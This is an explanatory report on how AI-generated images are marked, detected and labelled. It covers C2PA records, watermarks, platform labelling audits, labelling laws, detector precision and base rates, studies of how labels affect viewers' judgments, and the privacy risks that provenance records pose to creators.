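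These records are currently so rare that a tool for displaying them has almost nothing to show. PetaPixel spent two weeks in 2025 testing a Chrome extension from the software company Digimarc that displays C2PA records, and found it "mostly useless" for this reason. Camera makers told PetaPixel that they were waiting for news publishers to adopt the system, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to support it.

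In October 2026 the British government began a trial of Content Credentials, which are signed records of an item's origin, on some of its digital content. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* describes them as a way for people to confirm that an item really came from the government. But it directs readers to a separate tool, such as Adobe's Inspect page, to see the record, so people see it only if they choose to check.

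### What platforms label

In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55 per cent. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

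| Platform | AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. LinkedIn and Pinterest each scored 67 per cent because each could read the marks of two of the three companies. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, while Pinterest recognised pictures from OpenAI and Meta but not from Google. The scores therefore don't give the chance that any given AI picture will be labelled. LinkedIn's software would do badly on a platform where most AI pictures came from Meta.

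The test material was also fairly easy, because all three companies had promised to mark their output. The audit doesn't show how platforms treat unmarked fakes.

Indicator's tests measured the labels that platforms add themselves, but creators can also label their own posts. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* covers both kinds of label, using data that the research group AI Forensics collected in June 2025. The researchers took the top 30 search results for hashtags such as #health and #history in Spain, Germany and Poland, and two people independently judged which posts contained AI imagery. On TikTok, about a quarter did. Of those, 58 per cent had no label in the first sample and 41 per cent had none in the second, ten days later. On Instagram, 13 posts contained AI imagery, and three of them had a label.

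Creators had added the labels on all but one of the labelled TikTok videos. TikTok had told European regulators that it labelled over 4 million AI videos in a year. Both can be true if the platform hosts far more AI videos than that. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* looked at 354 TikTok accounts that post almost only AI content and had drawn more than 4.5 billion views. The accounts left about half of their AI posts unlabelled, and AI Forensics estimates that TikTok itself labelled less than 1.38 per cent.

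In the 2025 study, 53 per cent of TikTok videos made entirely of AI imagery had a label, compared with 17 per cent of those that combined AI with ordinary footage. A short AI clip in a genuine report could easily mislead people more than a video that is plainly artificial throughout. Meta requires users to disclose photorealistic AI video and realistic audio but not still images, so if its software fails to detect the mark on a realistic AI photograph, nobody else has to label it.

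Young and colleagues compared how five platforms displayed the same AI picture, made in Microsoft Designer with Content Credentials attached. LinkedIn displayed its pin automatically. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the screenshots show a label appearing after the uploader chose to disclose the use of AI. All five put further details behind a tap or click. The comparison shows how much the platforms rely on uploaders to disclose AI use, and somebody who wants to deceive people won't disclose it. One picture can't show how often the other four label AI pictures when the uploader doesn't disclose it, and Indicator's audits are better evidence on that.

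YouTube has since said, in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026), that from May 2026 it would label a video itself if its systems detected significant photorealistic AI use that the creator hadn't disclosed. The label now appears directly below the player, or on top of the video for Shorts, YouTube's short clips. For animated, unrealistic or slightly altered content, viewers still have to open the description. Indicator's figure of about 50 per cent dates from before this change, so YouTube may now do better.

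Creators can remove a label they think is wrong, except in a few cases, such as videos made with YouTube's own AI tools and files with a C2PA record of full AI generation. It makes sense to give a signed record more weight than a detector's estimate. But a dishonest creator who uses a generator that doesn't mark its output can presumably remove the label too, at least until someone at YouTube investigates.

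TikTok joined the steering committee of C2PA in July 2026 and says it is adopting Content Credentials. This may raise its score in a future audit, but Meta's place on the same committee hasn't raised Instagram's score much. Adobe's Andy Parsons, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the records and sometimes use them only internally. In those cases the first three steps have worked, but the platform doesn't show viewers the records.

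### Search and browsers still wait for a question

Google has made its checks easier to reach, but they still run only when somebody asks. 9to5Google reported in May 2026 that people could put a picture into Google Lens or Google Search's AI Mode and ask whether AI had made it, and that Chrome would get the same tools over the following weeks. They could also use Circle to Search, which looks up whatever is on a phone's screen. In October, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced the public release of the SynthID Detector site, where users also have to upload a file.

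A browser could read the C2PA record of every picture it loads, as Digimarc's extension was meant to do. At the rate in IPTC's count, someone who looked at 1,000 pictures on similar websites would see about two marks. Reading SynthID on every picture would find more AI images, but Google would have to run its reader far more often than the million or so times a day it does now. If the reader stayed on Google's servers, Chrome would also have to send Google every picture a person viewed, which many people would reasonably refuse.

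### What the law requires people to see

A law can require a hidden mark in the file, a public tool that reads the mark, or a visible notice. Only the notice reaches viewers who don't check for themselves, and some of the new laws require it much less clearly than they require hidden marks. The table follows Young and colleagues' January 2026 summary. The information on the Digital Services Act and the limits of Article 50 comes from *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, and the information on the duty China places on platforms comes from Mantzarlis.

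| Law | Hidden marks and tools | What viewers see | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI providers must mark output so that software can detect it | Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it; platforms that only distribute content have no duty | August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | None specified | Very large platforms must reduce risks, with prominent markings on deceptive AI media as one measure | In force |
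| California, AI providers | Must embed a hidden disclosure and offer a public checking tool | Must give users the option of a visible label | August 2026 |
| California, large platforms | Must detect provenance data and, where feasible, keep it | Must provide an interface that discloses it | January 2027 |
| California, camera and phone makers | Must offer users the option of signing | Nothing | January 2028 |
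| China | Providers must attach symbols to AI content and keep logs | Conspicuous labels on content that may mislead; platforms must review and label AI content | In force; platform duty since September 2025 |
| South Korea | None specified | Providers must clearly inform users when AI output is hard to tell from reality | January 2026 |
| India (draft) | A permanent identifier in AI content | Large platforms must ask uploaders about AI use, verify the answer and label the item | Not in force in January 2026 |

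Article 50 of the EU AI Act is mainly about marking AI-generated content. It requires Google to put a machine-readable mark in images made with Gemini, which Google already does, but it doesn't require Instagram to read the mark. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its global revenue, whichever is higher. The code of practice that explains how providers can comply was still being prepared in January 2026.

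The Digital Services Act fills part of the gap, because it applies to the biggest platforms. Among the measures a platform can take against risks on its service, Article 35 lists making deceptive AI media "distinguishable through prominent markings" and giving users an easy way to flag it. Because this is only one of several options, it is weaker than an order to label every AI picture. AI Forensics found that most AI posts on Instagram were unlabelled while the act was in force.

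California's law covers more of the steps between a file's creation and its viewing than any other law in the table. From January 2027, a large platform must check for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, keep it where feasible, tell users what it shows about AI or camera origin, and let them inspect it easily. Instagram could hardly keep ignoring C2PA records under that rule. But a platform might argue that a line in a menu satisfies the interface requirement. If that were enough, the law would make the information available without ensuring that most viewers see it.

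California's rules for AI companies and camera makers rely on user choice. AI companies must let users add a visible label but needn't add one by default, so Google's decision to let people remove its visible mark fits this approach. From 2028, camera makers must let owners sign their pictures, and an opt-in mode might satisfy that requirement. These options help people who want to prove how an image was made, but do little to stop others from hiding it.

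China goes furthest in making platforms responsible for what viewers see, and it also bans people from deleting or hiding the labels. India's draft would have given large platforms similar responsibility and required a visible label to cover a tenth of the picture. By March 2026, Indicator listed India among the places where labelling rules had passed or were about to take effect.

### Who gains and who loses

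Signing files and preserving their marks both raise the detection rate in the earlier formula for viewers protected, because software cannot read a mark that is missing. A platform that checks every upload for marks raises the checking rate for its files to 100 per cent. Displaying the result lets viewers act on it.

Suppose again that a fake gets 1,000,000 views. If the platform labels 30 per cent of such fakes, half of the viewers notice the label, and a fifth of those stop believing the picture, then labelling protects an average of 30,000 people per fake. At Instagram's labelling rate of 14 per cent, it protects about 14,000. Both figures are higher than the 11,200 protected when 2 per cent of viewers ran their own checks.

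Viewers gain most from these defaults because they don't have to do the checking themselves. Photographers and news organisations gain a way to show that their work is their own, provided platforms keep the provenance record. Creators who openly use AI lose something, since labels seem to reduce likes and shares. While labels depend mainly on disclosure, creators who don't disclose their AI use have an advantage over those who do. Automatic labelling would remove much of that advantage. YouTube has also said that a label alone won't affect whether it recommends a video or lets the creator earn money from it, which should reduce the disadvantage of disclosing.

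AI companies face a similar problem, because a generator that signs everything may lose users to one that doesn't. Legal duties help because they also apply to competitors. Privacy makes the best default less clear. Signing every photograph would help viewers, but a record that identified the camera could expose a protester or a source. Apple's design shows that a signature needn't identify the camera.

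Platforms have the weakest incentive to change. They would pay for the software and deal with complaints from creators, while most of the benefit would go to viewers, who rarely leave a platform because a label is missing. They also sell advertising around popular posts, whether or not AI made them. Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, told Indicator that platforms could implement C2PA tomorrow and "simply need the will to prioritize it". IPTC promotes these standards, so he may be understating the work involved. Still, LinkedIn already labels everything it receives from two of the three generators in the audit, which suggests that technical difficulty isn't the main obstacle.

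Better defaults would also leave most misleading posts without a label, because AI didn't make them. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found AI-generated images or video in 24 per cent of the misleading posts it sampled on TikTok, 19 per cent on YouTube, 7 per cent on Facebook and less than 5 per cent on both X and Instagram. Even if TikTok labelled every AI video correctly, about three quarters of the misleading posts sampled there would look the same as they do now.

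## The errors that automatic checking brings

A platform could label many more AI pictures by running a detector on every upload, since a detector works even on files whose generator left no mark. But a flag deserves much less trust when the detector scans everything than when it checks a picture somebody already suspected, because suspected pictures include a larger share of fakes than the feed as a whole.

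### Precision and the base rate

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of genuine items. The table compares the results when a platform runs it on 1,000,000 posts, 1 per cent of them fake, and when people run it on 10,000 posts they suspect, 30 per cent of them fake. All these rates are assumptions.

| | Every post | Suspected posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes among the items | 10,000 | 3,000 |
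| Fakes flagged | 9,500 | 2,850 |
| Genuine items flagged | 19,800 | 140 |
| Precision | 32% | 95% |
| Fakes among unflagged items | 0.05% | 2.1% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. In the first, genuine posts outnumber fakes by 99 to one, so even a 2 per cent error rate produces twice as many false flags as true ones. The general formula, which follows from Bayes' rule, is:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

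This comparison makes on-request checks look slightly better than they are. Genuine pictures that look odd to people may also be more likely to be wrongly flagged by the software, which would raise the false-alarm rate in the second column. The automatic scan also finds over three times as many fakes, including convincing ones that nobody would have thought to check.

The base rate also affects how to read a detector's score. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), an article on the mathematics of detecting AI text, notes that readers can treat a score such as "98% AI-generated" as a probability only if they know what share of texts the developers assumed to be AI-generated when they calibrated the tool. A score that is about right for an essay from a suspicious batch would be far too high for an essay chosen at random.

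Real detectors are often worse than the one in the table. In tests for *REALIS* (2026), a collection of real and AI images, detectors at their default settings wrongly flagged an average of 16 per cent of real images. The rate ranged from under 1 per cent for three detectors to 52–59 per cent for the worst. If 1 per cent of posts are fake and visual detectors perform at their average rates from the earlier test on images that had circulated online, about 2 per cent of the posts they flag would be fake. For Gemini, the most accurate system in that test, the figure would be about 23 per cent.

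Combining detectors doesn't necessarily help. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single image detector with an ensemble of several. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the single detector's precision was 57 per cent and the ensemble's was 13 per cent, because the ensemble raised over nine times as many false alarms. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, add that agreement between two tools means little if they share weaknesses.

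A platform could instead set the detector to flag only the clearest cases. To reach 95 per cent precision in the first column while still catching 95 per cent of fakes, it could flag at most one genuine post in 2,000, a false-alarm rate 40 times lower than the assumed 2 per cent. In practice, a more cautious setting also misses more fakes. If the detector caught only a fifth of them at that false-alarm rate, the platform would label about 2,000 fakes correctly and 500 genuine posts wrongly, and leave 8,000 fakes unlabelled.

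Low precision matters much less if a person looks at the flagged posts before anyone else sees a label. Jia and colleagues say that a detector score may be good enough to decide what to review but far too weak to support a public accusation. In the example, reviewers would examine 29,300 flagged posts instead of a million, and about one in three of the flagged posts would be fake. At two minutes each, the review would take roughly 980 hours instead of 33,000.

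### Why signed records and watermarks raise fewer false alarms

A program that reads a C2PA record verifies a signature and doesn't estimate anything, so an ordinary photograph won't acquire a valid record of AI generation by chance. A signed record can still mislead viewers, but only if somebody signs a false statement, steals a signing key, or displays a true statement badly.

Reading a watermark involves a statistical judgment, but designers can make false alarms rare. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's system with its rivals after setting each to wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of unmarked images. At that rate, the million posts would produce 990 false flags instead of 19,800. If every fake carried a watermark and the watermark reader found 95 per cent of them, 91 per cent of the flagged posts would be fake. If only half of the fakes carried one, the figure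 would still be about 83 per cent.

The 0.1 per cent rate is a test setting, and the live service may do better or worse. At that rate, a platform that scanned a billion genuine pictures would wrongly label a million of them. Gowal and colleagues expect software to check most of the content people share on the web for watermarks, so it will eventually matter whether the rate is one in a thousand or one in a million.

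Both methods miss far more AI images than a detector would in principle, because many never had a mark or have lost it. They also miss every real photograph with a false caption. When the public sees a label automatically, missing a fake usually does less harm than a false alarm, which leads thousands of people to think an honest photographer used AI. But a missing label also does some harm if viewers take it to mean the picture is genuine.

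### What people infer when there is no label

Research on fact-checking labels has found an "implied truth effect", in which people trust unlabelled posts more because they assume somebody has checked them. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested whether AI labels have a similar effect. In April 2025 they showed 24 social media posts, mostly from fact-checking sites, to 1,354 people from the US and the EU and asked whether each claim was true. Half of the posts had AI images and half had human-made ones, and half of the claims in each set were true.

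The researchers divided the participants into three groups. One saw no labels. Another saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image and on no others. In the last group, a third of the posts were labeled incorrectly, with some AI images left unlabeled and some human-made images labeled as AI. The researchers told both groups with labels that the platform marked images that might be AI-made.

Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9 per cent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 per cent when it didn't. The labels also had drawbacks. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none. The effect sizes are rough estimates for a typical person and post, calculated from the study's published odds ratios.

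| Type of post | Change in correct judgments |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | up about 3 percentage points |
| True claim, AI image | down about 5 points |
| False claim, human-made image | down about 3 points |
| True claim, human-made image | no significant change |

People seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false, and a missing label as a sign that it was true. The labels didn't make them think harder about the claims. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones with labels than without, though the difference was barely significant.

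The design partly explains that last result. Exactly half of the AI images went with true claims, so a label gave no information about whether a claim was true, and relying on it couldn't have improved people's judgments overall. Relying on labels would work better in a real feed if most of the AI images there supported false claims.

The third row is more worrying, because most misleading posts don't use AI. Suppose a person judges 1,000 misleading posts, 24 per cent of them with AI images, as in the TikTok sample described earlier, and the platform labels every AI image. By the estimates in the table, the person would make about seven more correct judgments on the 240 AI posts and about 23 fewer on the other 760 than without labels.

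The loss in a real feed is probably smaller. Participants had just read about the labelling system and saw labels on half of the posts, which made missing labels conspicuous. Someone who sees one label in 50 posts has less reason to draw conclusions from the other 49. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also note that Altay and Gilardi's earlier study of AI labels on news headlines found no such effect on unlabelled items. But a platform that advertises how thoroughly it labels AI content would encourage the mistake.

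### What people do with wrong labels

The group that saw some wrong labels still relied on the labels. It was worse than the group with only correct labels at rejecting false claims with AI images, and better at accepting true claims with AI images. This is the expected result when some AI images are missing their labels and people trust those images more. Wrong labels on human-made images made no significant difference, but each person saw only four of them.

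People were also poor at noticing the errors. Of those who saw wrong labels, 72 per cent said afterwards that some AI images had lacked a label, but so did 67 per cent of those whose labels were all correct. The question may have prompted these answers, but the small gap suggests that viewers can't be relied on to report a platform's mistakes. Still, 76 per cent favoured having labels on real platforms.

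*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, described earlier, also tested false labels. Thirty people looked at 240 faces, half AI-made and half photographs of real people. Some faces had no label, and some were labeled with the wrong origin.

The brain responses seemed to depend on the labels, and didn't clearly differ between real and AI faces. When a label was false, a brain signal associated with re-evaluating what one sees was 0.17 microvolts larger than for a face with no label. The eye movements changed more clearly. People's glances at labelled faces were about 5 per cent shorter, and they made about 4 per cent more glances at AI faces.

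The brain results are weak evidence. The plausible range for the 0.17-microvolt effect is −0.02 to 0.36, so the true effect could be zero, and the study didn't measure trust. A false label can also prompt a second look only if something about the face suggests its real origin. The researchers had first asked 169 people online to rate AI faces to find ones that looked artificial, so the study's false labels may have been easier to doubt than false labels on convincing pictures.

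The same paper describes an experiment in which Eiserbeck and colleagues showed people real photographs and described some of them as AI-generated. When people believed that a smile was fake, much of their usual early emotional response to it disappeared, but angry faces had the same effect either way. Wrongly labeling a genuine photograph of a survivor or a grieving parent as fake might therefore do damage that a later correction doesn't fully repair, although the researchers didn't test corrections.

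### Whether warnings lower trust in true content

Labels and warnings could make people doubt the true items that carry them, or doubt everything. The evidence for the first effect is fairly good. It includes the fall of about five points for true claims with AI images, and Altay and Gilardi's finding that AI labels reduced trust in headlines even when the headlines were true or written by humans. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, call this loss of trust in accurate content the "transparency penalty".

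Other studies have found no such penalty. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Yang in which AI labels had no significant effect on how accurate or credible people found the articles, or on whether they wanted to share them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* lists two more studies that found no significant effect on credibility or quality. It suggests that results vary partly because many researchers recruit volunteers who don't represent the public. Its own British sample, which was representative, did show the penalty.

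The context may matter too. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people read Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by humans, and had less trust in the ones they thought AI had written. But this happened only when they believed they were reading a mixture of human and AI profiles, and social media feeds also mix human and AI writing.

Studies agree less on whether doubt spreads to other content. Hoes and colleagues tested three ways of countering misinformation, and all three reduced belief in false information but also made people more suspicious of true information. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) also cites evidence that people who think content is AI-generated can lose trust in authentic content. But in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study, people who saw AI labels were no less likely to believe true claims with unlabelled,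 human-made images. In Ofcom's trial, labels on false posts raised average scores across a feed in which two thirds of the posts were true, so any loss on the true posts was smaller than the gain on the false ones.

A general warning that fakes are circulating probably spreads more doubt than a label on a particular post, because it doesn't tell people which items to doubt. Extra doubt is also harmful. Pfänder and Altay's review of 67 papers, which Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite, found that people are already more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news.

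Zhang and colleagues propose showing readers how much evidence supports a text instead of whether AI wrote it. In their test with 81 people, participants who saw no signal rated fabricated texts about as highly as accurate ones. With a display of how many claims had support, they rated accurate texts 4.15 points higher. But the researchers had set the display to be right every time. When they tested the software needed to produce it, its scores were barely better than chance at separating false answers from true ones. The idea is attractive, but for now the display would be unreliable, as labels of AI authorship already are.

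### Showing the public only high-confidence results

Young and colleagues, in their report for Microsoft, would reduce these errors by showing the public less. They worked through 60 combinations of results that software could get from a file's C2PA record, watermark and fingerprint. Only 20 of the combinations justify high confidence, and they all come down to two cases:

1. The file has a valid C2PA record, and the hash in the record matches the file.
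2. A watermark leads to a stored copy of the record, and the hash in that copy matches the file.

Platforms and public checking tools would show only these results, or at least keep weaker ones clearly separate. Forensic investigators could still see the weaker signals, such as a fingerprint that resembles one in a database. Journalists and human rights groups might also get them, since they treat a tool's result as one piece of evidence among several.

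The main reason for this caution is that people can manipulate the signals. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks that make genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine. Even an accurate signal can have this effect if the display leaves out too much. For example, a notice that somebody used AI to edit a news photograph may discredit the whole photograph, even if the AI changed only a patch of sky. Young and colleagues therefore want checking sites to show where the edits are and, if possible, a small copy of the original.

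The proposal would make public labels much more reliable, but it would leave most media unmarked. Young and colleagues accept that most files will fail both tests until C2PA is more widespread.

The rule would also hide some useful results. The watermark in the McConnell picture survived the screenshots, but a screenshot is a new file, so its hash can't match the one in the original record. Under a strict version of the proposal, a member of the public who checked a screenshot of the picture would not have seen the result that exposed it.

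This suggests a different rule for people who ask for a check. The argument for showing only high-confidence results is strongest for automatic labels, where the base rate is low and viewers have no particular reason for doubt. The second column of the first table covers people who upload a suspicious picture. If 30 per cent of such pictures carry a watermark, and the watermark reader finds 95 per cent of the marks with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, a positive result is right more than 99 per cent of the time. The result would still not show how much of the picture AI had made, but the tool could explain this limit.

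Unmarked pictures are a problem whatever the rule. Young and colleagues think people may grow more sceptical of them as signed media become common, and suggest that tools might then show a notice when they can't confirm where a picture came from. That would be more honest than showing nothing, but people might read it as an accusation.

### Privacy

Automatic display works better when more files have signed records, but those records can also expose the people who make the files. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* (July 2026) examines this danger. WITNESS, the human rights organisation that Gregory runs, supports provenance tools but wants legal and technical safeguards in place before the tools spread further. According to WITNESS's *Reclaiming trust together* (2026), the surveillance report sets out seven scenarios and groups the causes of harm into misuse of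 regulation, capture of the system's architecture, and mistakes in implementation.

In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Masnick (2026) quotes a scenario about a documentary filmmaker whose editing software adds Content Credentials. She enters her name when she installs the software, which by default attaches her account details to every file she exports. The setting to stop this is in an advanced panel she has never opened. She films a confrontation between managers and workers and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file includes her name.

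Creators in this scenario have the same problem of attention as viewers, because they don't look at what they are disclosing. Defaults that spare viewers the effort of checking can leave creators to find this out for themselves. A simple remedy here is that the software could leave identity out unless the user adds it.

Other risks are harder to remove. A government could require journalists to register their identity before their work can carry a valid record, and WITNESS points out that this would need no change to the standard. Someone who collects many of a photographer's files could also work out the photographer's movements from the times, places and device details, even if no single file reveals them. These scenarios are possible under the system, but they don't show how often such things happen.

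Paquin, who also worked on the Microsoft report, offers a partial reply in *Privacy for C2PA signers* (2026), which describes ways for signers to use a pseudonym or remain fully anonymous. For instance, a photographer documenting abuses could prove an affiliation with a news agency without the agency being able to tell which of its photographers took the picture. The agency couldn't reveal the name even if a government demanded it. These methods protect people only if their cameras and software support them, and they don't help if a law requires a name.

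Automatic checking can also reduce viewers' privacy. WITNESS warns that checking a file can create a record of who looked at it, without the viewer's knowledge. If people request checks themselves, that record would cover a few suspicious pictures, but automatic checks in a browser could extend it to everything they view. Platforms can avoid this by checking each file once, when somebody uploads it. They already have the file, so they needn't learn anything new about the people who view it.

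### One label for every use of AI

An accurate AI label can still give the wrong impression. Suppose a quarter of the million posts use AI, but only 10,000 posts are deceptive, all of them AI-made. A flawless system would label 250,000 posts, and anyone who treated the label as a warning of deception would be wrong about 96 per cent of them.

Masnick makes this complaint about the invisible watermarks that Anthropic began adding to Claude's text in 2026. People writing in a second language and some disabled people have good reasons to rely on AI tools, and a mark that shows only that some AI was used groups them with people who deceive. The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) adds that the mark covers even a grammar correction, while European law lets a publisher run a wholly AI-written article without a label if a named person takes responsibility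 for it.

Pictures have the same problem. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that Meta hurriedly changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images. The new wording is less accusatory, but it gives viewers less information.

Separate labels for edited and fully generated images would help, and people seem to respond to the difference. But when Höltervennhoff and colleagues held discussion groups with 18 people, most wanted a label on every AI image because they couldn't agree on which uses were harmless. Some suggested wording such as "enhanced with AI", and one worried that several labels would make the system too complicated. Software can't determine which uses are harmless by measuring how much of a picture AI changed, since removing one person from a photograph may change its whole meaning while altering only a few per cent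 of the pixels.
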